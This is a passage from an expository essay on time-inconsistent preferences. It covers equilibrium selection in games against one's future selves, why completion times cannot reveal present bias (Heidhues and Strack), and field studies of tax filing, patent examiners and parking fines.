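With δ = 0.9, the first self compares −1 for obeying with 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 for disobeying, and obeys. The second self, if called on to punish, compares −2 with 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 and also obeys. Since the numbers double at each step, every later self faces the same comparison on a larger scale. The plan is an equilibrium for any δ above 1/2, and with steeper punishments it is also an equilibrium for lower values. Similar plans could make the first self accept any other loss, so every possible level of utility is the outcome of some equilibrium.

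The threats work only because log x has no lower limit. By the fourth self the required consumption is about 0.0003, and it keeps falling rapidly. Vieille and Weibull prove that such equilibria disappear if utility in a single period has a lower bound and the discount function shows *weakly increasing patience*, meaning that the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t) never falls as t rises. Exponential discounting meets the second condition because its ratio is always δ. So do β-δ discounting, whose ratio is βδ at first and δ afterwards, and hyperbolic discounting. When both conditions hold and one action is better than all others within a period, the only equilibrium is to choose that action every time, whatever has happened before.

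The proof shows why a lower bound on utility is enough. Suppose that in some equilibrium the first self loses an average of 1 per period, using its own discount weights, compared with always taking the best action. This self could avoid any loss today by taking the best action. That is not worthwhile only if the losses from tomorrow onwards would then average at least 1/(1 − f), where f is today's share of the total weight. Under exponential discounting with δ = 0.9, f is 0.1, so those losses average at least 1.11. But the plan from tomorrow onwards is itself an equilibrium, so the argument applies again and gives losses of at least 1.23, 1.37 and so on without limit, which is impossible if utility has a lower bound.

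Present bias complicates the step from today to tomorrow, because today's self and tomorrow's self weigh the following days differently. Vieille and Weibull use increasing patience here, which ensures that today's judgement of the future is a weighted average of the judgements that later selves will make. So if today's self expects a large loss, at least one later self must expect one as large.

The theorem does not cover the task that costs 10, although the task seems to meet both conditions. No single day costs more than 11, and β-δ discounting has increasing patience. The theorem applies only when the person faces an identical decision in every period, whatever they did before. Its proof requires that the first self can act today without changing the rest of the game, but doing the task today removes it from tomorrow's choices. The theorem also does not cover the cigarette example, because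 today's cigarette affects tomorrow's health, or saving out of a fixed lifetime budget, which Vieille and Weibull explicitly exclude.

A more basic reason the theorem offers little help in inferring β is that, in the problems it covers, every self agrees on the best action for every day. They all choose that action whether β is 0.5 or 1, so their behaviour is predictable but contains no information about present bias. In the task and the cigarette example, by contrast, the selves disagree about who should make the effort or resist the temptation. This disagreement makes behaviour depend on β and also allows several equilibria.

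The existence of several solutions does not depend on carefully chosen numbers. *Multiple solutions under quasi-exponential discounting* (2009) proves that problems with several solutions form an open set, so a sufficiently small change to such a problem leaves it with several solutions. This holds even when there are very few actions and circumstances. In the task, every β between 0.714 and 0.769 gives the same four cycles.

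### Proposals for choosing an equilibrium

Strotz's consistent planner chooses the best of the plans that later selves would follow. For the self on day 1 of the task, that is the cycle that starts on day 2, which costs only 8.25. But if the day-2 self chooses in the same way, that self will switch to the cycle that starts on day 3. Each self most prefers the plan in which the next self does the work, so choosing the best equilibrium afresh each day brings back the original inconsistency.

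*Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (Huang and Zhou, 2018) selects among multiple equilibria by calling one *optimal* only if it is at least as good as every other in every situation that could arise. It shows that an optimal equilibrium exists for a broad class of problems in which a person chooses when to stop and collect a payoff, such as when to sell an asset. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (Huang, 2017) studies such problems with separate periods and no last date.

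Huang and Zhou's argument relies on people being less impatient about distant delays than about immediate ones. Suppose that under one equilibrium a person stops in only some of the situations where they would stop under another. In a situation where they would stop only under the second, their current self prefers to wait if the first equilibrium holds. Their earlier selves, for whom the wait is further off, prefer this even more strongly. The equilibrium with less stopping is therefore better for every self. But Huang and Zhou assume that the payoff from stopping is never negative, and in the task it is a cost. The table shows that no cycle in the task is best for every self.

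When time is continuous, a selection rule may be needed just to exclude trivial equilibria. Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Equilibria of Time-inconsistent Stopping for One-dimensional Diffusion Processes*, note that under the weakest definition, stopping immediately in every situation is always an equilibrium, because waiting an instant makes no difference if the self an instant later will stop anyway. Many problems have a continuum of equilibria under this definition. They therefore compare stricter definitions, which require that a self would not gain by waiting for a short but positive time.

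Narayana Kocherlakota proposed a different approach in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996). As Nozawa (2015) explains in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, an acceptable plan must be an equilibrium and must have the same value to the current self after every possible history. Among such plans, the person follows one with the highest value. The values must be equal because, if one history left the person worse off than another, they could restart the plan from the better position. Threats to punish a lapse would then not be credible.

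In the cigarette example, the test of equal values excludes the rule against smoking. The rule is worth 0 to a self who has never lapsed and −12 to a self who has, so after a lapse the person would forgive themselves and go back to the rule. Knowing this, they would lapse. Smoking every day passes the test because it is worth −12 to every self, whatever happened earlier.

Reconsideration-proofness has an even odder effect on the task if one applies it to every day on which the task is still undone, because it then selects a plan that no self prefers to any of the four cycles. None of the cycles qualifies, because the cost to the current self rises and falls between 8.25 and 10. The self on day 3 of the third cycle, for example, could restart the plan at the point where acting is due tomorrow. The equilibrium in which each self acts with probability 0.3 qualifies because every self bears a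 cost of exactly 10, although no self in any cycle bears more than that and most bear less.

Geir Asheim's 1997 criterion, revision-proofness, instead rules out plans that later selves would agree to change. *Revision proofness* (Ales and Sleet, 2014) describes it as robustness to joint departures by several players. In the task, this criterion favours the cycles. If the self on day 3 doesn't act, someone on day 4, 5 or 6 would have to act to avoid an intolerable delay, and that self would rather wait for day 7. So no group of selves can change the cycle in a way that benefits all its members. But moving from the random plan to one of the cycles would help some selves and hurt none.

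Revision-proofness may not rule out many equilibrium paths in other problems. Ales and Sleet find that in an important class of games, carefully specifying what happens after departures from a path can make many equilibrium paths revision-proof, and sometimes all of them.

Even if economists agreed on a criterion for selecting an equilibrium, real people might not follow it. An equilibrium persists because each self's choice is best given what that self expects later selves to do, and one self may be unable to change those expectations. In Dong's model, under mild conditions, an equilibrium without a bright-line rule is worse for every self than some equilibrium with one, at least for people whose past use is near or above the line. Someone who has given up on self-control might well be in the worse equilibrium. Vieille and Weibull decline to take a position for or against such criteria.

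A selection rule can sometimes be tested. If the first self always got their favourite cycle, nobody would finish the task on day 3. Anyone with a β of up to 0.91 would finish on day 2, and everyone else would finish on day 1. A single completion on day 3 would therefore refute the rule for this task, provided the observer had the costs right and the person was sophisticated. An observer who assumed the rule might instead conclude that the person had misjudged their own bias or faced a higher cost on the first two days.

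### Leaving the equilibrium open

Econometricians face the same difficulty when they study competition between firms. If a route can support only one of two airlines, there is one equilibrium in which only the first flies it and another in which only the second does. Elie Tamer in 2003, and later Federico Ciliberto and Tamer in a study of American airline routes, estimated such games without assuming how firms settle on one equilibrium. They kept every set of parameters that could produce the observed pattern of entry under some way of choosing among equilibria.

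The same method works for a person's game against their later selves. Suppose an observer sees someone finish the task on day 3 and knows that there is no deadline, that the person is sophisticated, that δ = 1 and that the disutility of effort is 10. If only cycles are allowed, the observer keeps every β for which some cycle starts on day 3. A two-day delay is tolerable at these values, so β is at most 0.83. An observer who does not know the deadline gets the same identified set.

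Allowing random equilibria makes the set larger. If every self acts with the same probability p, indifference requires β(10 + 1/p) = 10. Any β below 10/11 (about 0.91) gives a p below 1, so the person may finish on day 3. No other equilibrium of this game can raise the limit, because above 0.91 a self would rather act than wait even one day.

The two limits are close for a completion on day 3 but further apart for longer delays. If the person finishes on day 20, the cycles alone imply a β of at most 10/29, or 0.34. With random equilibria the limit is still 0.91. Most of the extra values make such a long delay very unlikely, though. With β = 0.9, each self in the random equilibrium acts with probability 0.9, so the chance of waiting 19 days in a row is one in ten billion billion. The identified set for a single completion includes every β that makes the observation possible, however improbable.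 With many observations, the frequencies of different completion dates would matter too.

Ciliberto and Tamer's method uses the frequency of each outcome. The share of cases with a given outcome must be at least the share in which it is the only equilibrium outcome, and at most the share in which it is one of the possible outcomes. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group finish the task on day 1 and the rest finish later. Day 1 is the only possible outcome for people with a β above 0.91 and one of several for everyone else, so anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent of the group could have a β above 0.91. At least 40 per cent must therefore have some present bias, regardless of which equilibrium anyone plays.

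An observer can get a single figure for the share of people with no present bias by making further assumptions. If everyone has a β of either 1 or 0.75, and those with 0.75 are equally likely to follow each of the four cycles, then a quarter of those with 0.75 finish on day 1, and the share with no present bias must be about 47 per cent. These assumptions also imply that equal numbers will finish on days 2, 3 and 4, which the observer can check. But even if they do, the 47 per cent depends on an assumption about day 1 that the observer cannot confirm from the data. The completion dates would be exactly the same if everyone had β = 0.75, 60 per cent followed the cycle that starts on day 1, and the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

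## When costs are unseen, completion times fit any discount function

In the worked examples so far, the observer has known what the task costs and has struggled with unknown deadlines, mistaken beliefs and multiple equilibria. In Heidhues and Strack's model, the observer knows the deadline and the equilibrium is unique, but only the person doing the task sees what it would cost on a given day. Heidhues and Strack prove that the observer can then learn nothing about β or δ from completion times.

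### Waiting for an easier day

A person with no present bias can have a good reason to put off a task. If paying a fine is a nuisance on a busy day but easy on a quiet one, it makes sense to wait for a quiet day while there is still time. Economists call the value of being able to wait the *option value of waiting*. It is large when costs vary a lot and many days remain, and it is gone by the last day. People waiting for an easy day therefore tend to finish late, as procrastinators do.

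Heidhues and Strack, in *Identifying Procrastination from the Timing of Choices*, say that people treat late completion as a sign of present bias because they assume a patient exponential discounter would have no reason to wait. That assumption holds if the task is equally hard every day, but not if it might be easier tomorrow.

Their model allows for this, because each day's payoff is drawn independently from the same distribution and the person sees it before deciding. The payoff is the benefit minus the cost, so it is negative for a chore and may be positive for something like taking a day off. The penalty for missing the deadline falls on the following day, and can be zero for an optional task or infinite for a compulsory one. Unlike in the earlier examples, there is no further penalty for each day of delay.

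The observer knows the deadline and every completion rate, but not the payoff distribution.

### Why completion rates rise towards the deadline

On each day, the person does the task if its payoff is greater than the continuation value, which is what leaving the task for later is worth to them now. On the last day, T, leaving the task means paying the penalty P tomorrow, so the continuation value is v(T) = −βδP. For a sophisticated person, each earlier value follows from the next one:

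v(t) = βδ × p × a + δ × (1 − p) × v(t + 1).

Here p is the probability that tomorrow's self will do the task, and a is the average payoff if that self does it. The second term covers the case in which tomorrow's self also waits. It has no separate β because v(t + 1) already includes one. Today's self multiplies payoffs after tomorrow by β only once, as tomorrow's self does.

For someone who misjudges their own bias, p and a describe what they expect tomorrow's self to do. They expect that self to act if the payoff exceeds (β̂/β) × v(t + 1), but it will actually act if the payoff exceeds v(t + 1).

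If a self who is indifferent always waits, working back from the last day gives exactly one continuation value for each day, and so only one equilibrium. Some rule for ties is necessary because, as Heidhues and Strack point out, an observer could otherwise explain any record by supposing that the task never costs anything, so the person never cares when they do it. With this rule, multiple equilibria are not the reason for anything the observer fails to learn in this model.

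Heidhues and Strack's first theorem is that the continuation value never rises as the deadline approaches, so the completion rate never falls. The reason is easiest to see for a chore. Someone who waits on the last day faces the discounted penalty. If they wait on the day before, their last-day self may incur the penalty, which is a day further off and so weighs no more than it will on the last day. Or their last-day self may do the task, which they expect only if it is less of a burden than the penalty. Either way, waiting is no worse on the second-to-last day than on the last. The same comparison works for every earlier pair of days.

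When the task is pleasant, later selves are too eager to take a small payoff at once, so today's self is glad whenever one of them waits for a better payoff. With more days left, later selves have more chances to do this, so waiting is worth more.

Neither argument depends on how large β and δ are, or on whether the person predicts their own behaviour correctly. The model therefore predicts that everyone's completion rate climbs towards the deadline. A fall in one person's rate would refute the model but would not point to any particular β. The sophisticated person in the earlier examples, who would act on day 3 or day 7 but on no day in between, does not contradict the theorem, because those cycles depended on the daily charge for delay.

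### Two completion rates and three explanations

The converse is a bigger problem for the observer. Suppose a task has a two-day deadline and a penalty of 10. The observer sees that 30 per cent of people do it on day 1 and 50 per cent of the rest on day 2. Each column of this table describes a kind of person who would produce exactly these rates. In every column, the three possible costs have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

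| | β = 1, δ = 1 | β = 0.7, δ = 1 | β = 1, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible costs | 2, 7, 12 | 2, 4.56, 12 | 2, 3.34, 12 |
| Cost of waiting on day 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Cost of waiting on day 1 | 7 | 4.558 | 3.338 |

If the time-consistent person with δ = 1 waits on day 2, they incur the penalty of 10, so they do the task if it costs 2 or 7, which happens half the time. On day 1, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so they do the task if it costs 2. If it costs 7 they are indifferent, so they wait. The completion rates are therefore 30 per cent on day 1 and 50 per cent on day 2.

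For the present-biased person, the penalty weighs 0.7 × 10 = 7 on day 2, so they do the task if it costs 2 or 4.56. On day 1, the expected cost of waiting, after discounting, is 0.7 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4.56 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.558. This is just below 4.56, so they do the task only if it costs 2. The rates are again 30 per cent on day 1 and 50 per cent on day 2.

The person in the last column is impatient but time-consistent. On day 1, the penalty is two days away, so its weight is 0.49. The expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3.34) + 0.49 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.338, which gives the same completion rates.

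Present bias makes waiting more attractive, but a lower middle cost can offset this by making acting more attractive too. With δ = 1, a middle cost of 5.6β/(1 − 0.2β) gives the right rates for any β above 1/3. For a smaller β, the lowest cost must also be lower. If it is 0, a middle cost of 5β/(1 − 0.2β) works for every β.

The costs in the second column also fit a naive person with β = 0.7. On day 1, this person expects tomorrow's self to do the task at any cost below 10, but that self will do it only at a cost below 7. The mistake makes no difference because no possible cost lies between 7 and 10.

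In this example, even an observer who knew the costs could not determine β exactly. With costs of 2, 7 and 12, every sophisticated person with a β above 0.7 behaves like the time-consistent person, because they regard waiting as costing more than 7 on day 2 and 7 or less on day 1. Different values of β lead to the same behaviour here because only three costs are possible. If the cost could take any value in a range, a small change in β would usually change the completion rates slightly.

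### How the proofs construct the costs

Heidhues and Strack prove in their second theorem that the same can be done for a sophisticated person with any number of days. If the completion rates never fall and lie strictly between 0 and 1, then for any β, δ and penalty, some payoff distribution produces those rates.

Their proof sets one possible payoff equal to each day's continuation value. The self is indifferent and waits if that payoff comes up on that day, but acts if it comes up the next day, when the continuation value is lower. The probability of this payoff must therefore equal the rise in the completion rate from one day to the next, just as the middle cost in the two-day example has a probability of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The rates must never fall because a probability cannot be negative.

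The remaining probability goes to payoffs so good that every self accepts them or so bad that no self does. A sophisticated person predicts later behaviour correctly, so the equations that determine the payoffs are linear, and we can solve them one at a time, working back from the deadline.

Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, explain that each rise in the completion rate lets the observer fill in a part of the distribution that earlier choices do not constrain. They add that the proof does not directly extend to tasks with a series of deadlines and a further penalty for missing each one, because the completion rate drops after each deadline.

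Heidhues and Strack's result holds even if the task is never a pleasure. The distribution in their proof includes some pleasant days, which may seem odd for something like a tax return, but if the lowest cost is 0 and each intermediate cost makes one day's self indifferent, the equations still have a solution for every β and δ. An observer who is sure that the task is always a burden therefore learns no more about β.

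A third theorem covers fully naive people, with the additional conditions that δ is below 1 and that there is a real penalty. Naive people mispredict their later choices, so the proof cannot use the same linear equations. Instead, it works roughly as follows:

1. Guess a continuation value for each day, with the values falling towards the deadline.
2. Take the rise in the completion rate between each pair of days, and spread that much probability evenly over the payoffs between the two continuation values.
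3. Work out the continuation values that a naive person would really have under this distribution.
4. Look for a guess for which the calculated values are the same as the guessed ones.

At least one guess always reproduces itself. Higher guesses lead to better payoffs, which raise the continuation values of anyone who believes they will be time-consistent. Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a procedure with this property, applied to guesses within a suitable range, has such a guess.

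For people who know about their bias, better payoffs can make waiting less valuable. In their 2019 working paper, Heidhues and Strack give an example with three days, an optional task, β = 1/8 and δ = 1. Each day, the task's payoff is 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 0.25 otherwise. On day 2, a sophisticated person values waiting at only 1.1875/8 = 0.148, and so accepts even the 0.25. A tax of 0.125 on doing the task reduces the lower payoff to 0.125, but reduces the value of waiting on day 2 only to 0.133, so the person now rejects the lower payoff that day and waits. As a result, the value of waiting on day 1 rises from 0.148 to 0.162, although every payoff is lower.

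Neither proof covers people who are partially naive. Heidhues and Strack say they do not think the restriction matters economically, but they do not prove this. The restriction makes no difference in the two-day example, because the costs in the second column fit a person with β = 0.7 and any β̂ from 0.7 to 1.

### If the observer knows the average cost and its variance

An observer might know roughly how burdensome a task is on average and how much the burden varies. Heidhues and Strack show that the observer still cannot rule out a time-consistent person with δ = 1 if the task is compulsory or the observer doesn't know the penalty.

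If a person has β = δ = 1, adding the same amount to every payoff, including the penalty's, doesn't change their decisions, and neither does multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. The observer can therefore take any distribution that fits the completion rates, rescale it to get the right variance, and then shift it to get the right mean.

Suppose the second column of the table is correct, with β = 0.7 and costs of 2, 4.56 and 12. The average cost is 7.51 and the standard deviation is 4.57. A time-consistent person with possible costs of 1.21, 6.46 and 11.71 and a penalty of 9.61 has the same average cost, standard deviation and completion rates.

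An observer who knows the penalty can sometimes rule out a time-consistent person with δ = 1. Suppose instead that the present-biased person's costs are 4, 5.05 and 7, with the same probabilities as before and a penalty of 10. The completion rates are still 30 and 50 per cent, but the average cost is 5.71 and the standard deviation is 1.34. The time-consistent person skips the task on day 2 only if it costs at least 10, so the task would have to cost at least that much half the time to match the 50 per cent completion rate. To bring the average down to 5.71, the other costs would have to average 1.42 or less, and the standard deviation would then be at least 4.29, more than the present-biased person's 1.34.

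But knowing the penalty does not always help. The original costs were 2, 4.56 and 12. A time-consistent person with costs of about 1.05, 7 and 11.6 has the same average and standard deviation, and faces the same penalty of 10.

Assuming that the distribution is smooth doesn't help the observer, because Heidhues and Strack can also construct distributions without lumps. They suggest that knowing something about the distribution's shape, for example that it is symmetric, might narrow down β. They also warn that anyone who makes such an assumption should justify it carefully, since the conclusion may depend on it.

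### What happens when the observer assumes a distribution

Economists usually assume that costs follow a standard distribution and estimate its parameters together with β. Heidhues and Strack give two examples of how this can go wrong.

The first concerns a parking fine that a sophisticated person must pay within thirty days or suffer a loss of 5. It compares two people. For both, δ is 1 and the daily cost of paying follows a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. One person has β = 1 and a median cost of 2.72. The other has β = 0.8, a median cost of 1.62 and more variation in cost. Their completion rates differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both are about 73 per cent on the last day.

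Here the observer has guessed the right kind of distribution, and the two people's completion rates differ slightly. With unlimited data, the observer could therefore tell them apart, but a real dataset might be too small. Detecting a gap of half a percentage point on the last day alone would require about 30,000 people who had still not paid by then.

In the second example, the observer assumes the wrong distribution. A time-consistent person with δ = 1 has five days to do a compulsory task. The payoff follows a uniform distribution centred on zero, meaning that every value in its range is equally likely. The observer knows the exact completion rates, the mean and variance of the payoffs, and that δ = 1. They choose a distribution and find the β that makes the observed behaviour most likely.

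In *Online Appendix for Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) repeat the exercise with more days and with a naive person whose true β is 0.9. The table gives the estimates of β when the observer assumes naivety. Assuming sophistication changes them by at most about 0.03.

| Assumed distribution | True β = 1, 5 days | True β = 1, 30 days | True β = 1, 60 days | True β = 0.9, 5 days |
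|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

With five days of data on a time-consistent person, the four wrong distributions give estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82. The normal distribution illustrates why. The true completion rates on the first four days are 26, 30, 38 and 50 per cent. If payoffs were normally distributed with the same mean and variance, a time-consistent person's rates would be 21, 26, 35 and 50 per cent, because a normal distribution includes rare, very good days that a uniform one does not, and the person would wait longer for one. Present bias makes a good future day less attractive, so a naive person with β = 0.82 would have rates of 26, 30, 37 and 50 per cent, nearly matching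 the true rates. The observer therefore infers present bias because the person acts sooner than a time-consistent person would under the assumed distribution, which is the opposite of procrastination.

An observer can hardly tell from the fit that they have assumed the wrong cost distribution. If they also have to estimate the mean and variance, an extreme value distribution with a naive β of 0.81 matches the true distribution's log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, to five decimal places.

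The error can also go the other way. When the true payoffs follow a logistic distribution and the person is time-consistent (β = 1), assuming an extreme value distribution gives an estimated β of 1.19, while assuming a Laplace distribution gives 0.96. A longer record does not always help. In the table, the estimates for the time-consistent person improve as the number of days grows, but those for the naive person with β = 0.9 eventually move further from the truth.

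### Costs that carry over from one day to the next

In Heidhues and Strack's model, people face a new cost each day, unrelated to the last. In Hyndman and Bisin's continuous-time model, the cost drifts up and down at random, so a task that is hard now will probably still be hard in an hour. The person receives a fixed reward shortly after completing the task.

When there is no deadline, an exponential discounter does the task as soon as the cost falls to a fixed fraction of the reward. The fraction is k/(1 + k), where k is the positive solution of ½σ²k(k + 1) = ρ. Here σ measures how much the cost fluctuates, and ρ is the discount rate. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.344, so for a reward of 10 the person acts once the cost falls to 3.44.

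Hyndman and Bisin conclude that a sophisticated person whose present self is in control for only an instant behaves like an exponential discounter whose reward is β times as large. With β = 0.8 and a reward of 10, this person would act once the cost reached 2.75, as would a time-consistent person with a reward of 8. If this is right, an observer who doesn't know how much the person values the reward cannot learn β from any number of completion times. A fully naive person would be easy to recognise, because they would never do the task.

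In a 2020 draft, Hyndman and Bisin said the equivalence also held with a deadline, but dropped this claim from the 2021 version. In that version, an exponential discounter accepts higher costs as the deadline approaches. In the simulations, a sophisticated person whose present self is in control for almost no time will accept only lower and lower costs, until the deadline forces a decision. Many of these people therefore finish at the start or at the deadline, and few finish in between.

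A sophisticated person leaves the task to the next self just before the deadline, and the reason for this also seems to cast doubt on Hyndman and Bisin's result without a deadline. Suppose the cost is 2, the reward is 10 and β is 0.8. The cost is below 2.75, so every self is supposed to act. Acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. But if the next self will act an instant later at practically the same cost, waiting is worth 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4. The present self would rather wait, so always acting when the cost is below 2.75 does not appear to be an equilibrium.

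Hyndman and Bisin suggest that the cluster of completions at the deadline could help distinguish sophisticated people from exponential discounters. This would work only if the observer knew how costs change over time.

### The limits of the result

Heidhues and Strack stress that their theorems cover only one kind of task, which excludes tasks whose benefits start to accumulate as soon as the person finishes. The theorems also do not imply that β cannot be identified from other kinds of behaviour. For example, within the β-δ model, someone who pays to restrict their own later choices reveals time inconsistency. Even for the same task, an observer who also knew what people would pay each day to keep the option of doing it later could narrow down β and δ.

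The model also assumes that nobody forgets the task. Forgetting could make an individual's completion rate fall, which the model does not allow.

A group's completion rate can fall over time even if everyone in it fits the model. Suppose half of a group do a task on the first of three days, and the other half always wait until the third. The group's completion rates are then 50 per cent, 0 and 100 per cent, although no individual's rate falls. This makes the model harder to refute with group data, but it does not make β easier to find. The theorems show that an observer who could follow each type of person separately would learn nothing about β, and an observer who sees only the group has less information.

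The theorems also leave open how common present bias is. Heidhues and Strack say it may well be a major reason why some people finish at the last minute, but that timing alone cannot show this.

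## What studies of taxes, patents, parking fines and student work show

If an observer knows nothing about the cost of a task, completion times are consistent with any value of β. Researchers who study real deadlines therefore either assume something about costs or look for further evidence, such as how people react to a reminder or a change in pay.

### Tax returns in Boston

In *Procrastination in the Field*, Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017) studied 22,526 tax returns that low-income people filed at free tax-help centres in Boston between 2005 and 2008. The centres closed at the filing deadline in mid-April. Nobody in the sample owed tax, and the average refund was $1,420, so filing later mainly meant getting the money later. About 9 per cent of people filed in the last seven days.

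Martinez and colleagues first fitted a model of an exponential discounter. In the model, filing costs a fixed amount plus a random amount that changes daily, and the refund arrives two or three weeks later. The best fit was a fixed cost of $3.34 and a daily δ of 0.536. Someone that impatient would value a $1,420 refund due in two weeks at 23 cents. Even so, the model predicted too little filing in the week before the deadline, when 1.18 per cent of the sample filed on an average day, compared with a prediction of 0.65 per cent.

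They then allowed for present bias and estimated β at 0.92, assuming that people are fully naive, that δ is 0.99999 and that the fixed cost is $3. Without present bias, fitting the same data with that δ required a fixed cost of $2,199, because a patient person gains almost nothing by postponing a cost. Putting off a cost of $2,199 for a day saves about 2 cents, and getting a typical refund a day later loses 1.4 cents. With β = 0.92, putting off a cost of $3 saves 24 cents.

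The β estimate of 0.92 depends on the assumed cost of $3. With a cost of $2, $5 or $10, the estimate is 0.98 or 0.99 and the fit is almost as good. The estimate depends even more on how much the cost varies from day to day, which the model fixes at a standard deviation of about $1.80. Martinez and colleagues also simulated an exponential discounter with a daily δ of 0.99 and sixty times as much variation. This person's completion rate rose from about 3 per cent early in the season to about 40 per cent at the end, roughly as in the data. They reject this explanation because, ten working days before the deadline, such a person would file only if it were at least $210 less trouble than usual. That is more than twenty hours' pay for people in the sample, who earned about $9 an hour. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about what filing costs people, which the filing dates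 cannot confirm.

Present bias mainly improves the fit near the deadline. Over the whole season, the very impatient exponential model has a higher log-likelihood (−65,402) than the present-bias model (−66,023). The comparison is not quite fair, because the exponential model uses the actual filing rates as people's expectations, whereas the present-bias model calculates those expectations.

In 2008 the American government sent most taxpayers a stimulus payment of $300 to $1,200, and its announcements gave the impression that people who filed earlier would be paid earlier. Recipients filed 1.9 days earlier than in previous years, relative to the change among people who were not eligible, with a standard error of about a day. The present-bias model had predicted 2.3 days and the exponential model 0.3. This is good evidence against extreme impatience but weaker evidence for present bias, because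 a more patient exponential discounter whose filing costs varied a lot would also file sooner for a larger payment.

In the other test, 1,114 of the filers chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. About a third were less patient when the earlier payment was immediate than when it was six months away, and they filed 2.6 days later than the rest on average. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, in *Procrastination and Impatience*, found a similar link among people who had to play an online game, apply to a university and complete a mandatory survey. Impatient people took longer over the game and the application, where delay had a downside, but not over the survey. However, the researchers measured impatience rather than present bias, and an impatient exponential discounter would also delay.

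The published version, *Procrastination in the Field* (2023), concludes that predictions of how people respond to changed incentives are inaccurate if they leave out present bias. But the amount of procrastination it implies may be small. In the 2017 draft, 71 per cent of those who filed in the final week were potential procrastinators, meaning they had overestimated their chance of filing sooner. On average, final-week filers put that chance at 95.04 per cent, when it was 94.85 per cent.

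*Time-Inconsistency and Saving* reports a very different estimate for similar people making a different decision. In its experiment, low-income tax filers could put their refund into an account that was hard to withdraw from. The paper estimates β at 0.34 over eight months.

### Patent examiners and employee benefits

Patent examiners in the United States must meet a work quota every two weeks and another every quarter. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, found that examiners finished nearly half of their first substantive reports on applications immediately before a deadline.

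Frakes and Wasserman (2020) do not regard bunching before deadlines as proof of procrastination, so they looked for other signs of it. In *Procrastination at the Patent Office?*, they report that bunching jumped as soon as examiners began working from home, where self-control is probably harder. They conclude that procrastination explains "at least some portion" of the bunching, but do not estimate β. Their argument assumes that working from home affects self-control more than it affects other reasons for delay. But an examiner at home may have more freedom to rearrange the week, and more reason to do so when a child is ill or a plumber is due. A time-consistent examiner might then also leave more work until the end.

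In *Examining Patent Examiners*, Nakajima, Sasaki and Tamura (2020) estimate β for individual examiners from how well they do their work rather than when they finish it. They treat the two-week quota as the examiner's plan, compare it with what the examiner did, and find that more than half of examiners are present-biased. But the patent office sets the quota, so an examiner who departs from it may never have wanted to work steadily and may be time-consistent.

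Jeffrey Brown and Alessandro Previtero studied employees who had a fixed period to choose a health plan, and classed those who waited until the end as procrastinators. These employees were also less likely to join a voluntary retirement savings plan, and contributed less if they did. Late enrolment therefore seems to reflect a lasting trait, but the trait could be present bias, forgetfulness or a dislike of paperwork.

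### Parking fines with several deadlines

In New York, a parking fine increases each time the driver misses one of a series of deadlines. Heidhues and Strack's proof does not directly cover tasks with several deadlines, so Heffetz and colleagues used simulations to test whether the extra deadlines help identify β.

In the main example, the deadlines are on days 20, 40 and 60, and missing each one adds 20 to the fine. Anyone who has still not paid after day 60 faces a further cost of 10. Paying takes no effort on 1 per cent of days. On the other days, the cost of the effort is equally likely to be any amount up to 1,485. The discount factor δ is 1.

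They then gave a person β = 0.8 and adjusted the cost distribution to match the behaviour of someone with β = 1 as closely as possible. For a naive person, the best match had effortless days 0.9 per cent of the time and a maximum cost of about 1,090. Their equations give these completion rates on three of the days:

| | Day 40 | Day 41 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| β = 0.8, same costs | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
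| β = 0.8, adjusted costs | 3.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

The match is close because a person pays when the effort required is less than β times what they expect to save by not waiting. If that effort is spread evenly over a range, reducing β by a fifth and the range by about a fifth leaves the chance of paying almost unchanged. The best match reduces the range by slightly more, because lower effort in future also reduces the loss from waiting.

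The result was much the same for a sophisticated person, for penalties that grew or shrank from one deadline to the next, and for two or four deadlines. Heffetz and colleagues conclude that nobody could reasonably separate β from costs in practice. An observer with several million fines could detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, but would also have to be sure that costs were spread evenly, since a more flexible distribution could bring the rates even closer.

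### Forgetting

People also miss deadlines because they forget. In the model used by Heffetz and colleagues, a person can pay a fine only on days when they have it in mind. In the main example, 70 per cent of people have it in mind on the first day. Someone who remembers it today has a 98 per cent chance of remembering it tomorrow, and someone who has forgotten it has a 5 per cent chance. People in the model may or may not realise how forgetful they are.

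Forgetting of this kind lowers completion rates, but they still rise before each deadline and drop after it. Changing the cost distribution can again hide most of the effect. If people don't realise that they forget, effortless days are about twice as common in the best match, and the maximum cost is about half as large. This match is not as close as the one for present bias, though Heffetz and colleagues doubt that a real dataset would show the difference.

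Faster forgetting is easier to see. Suppose that someone who remembers the fine has an 80 per cent chance of remembering it the next day, someone who has forgotten it has a 20 per cent chance, and anyone who remembers it on a given day has a 5 per cent chance of paying that day. Among people who haven't paid, the share who remember the fine falls from 70 per cent on the first day to 61 per cent on the second and 56 per cent on the third. The completion rate therefore falls from 3.5 to 3.1 to 2.8 per cent, even though a deadline is approaching. Without forgetting, no individual's rate would fall between deadlines, but a group's rate still could if its members differ.

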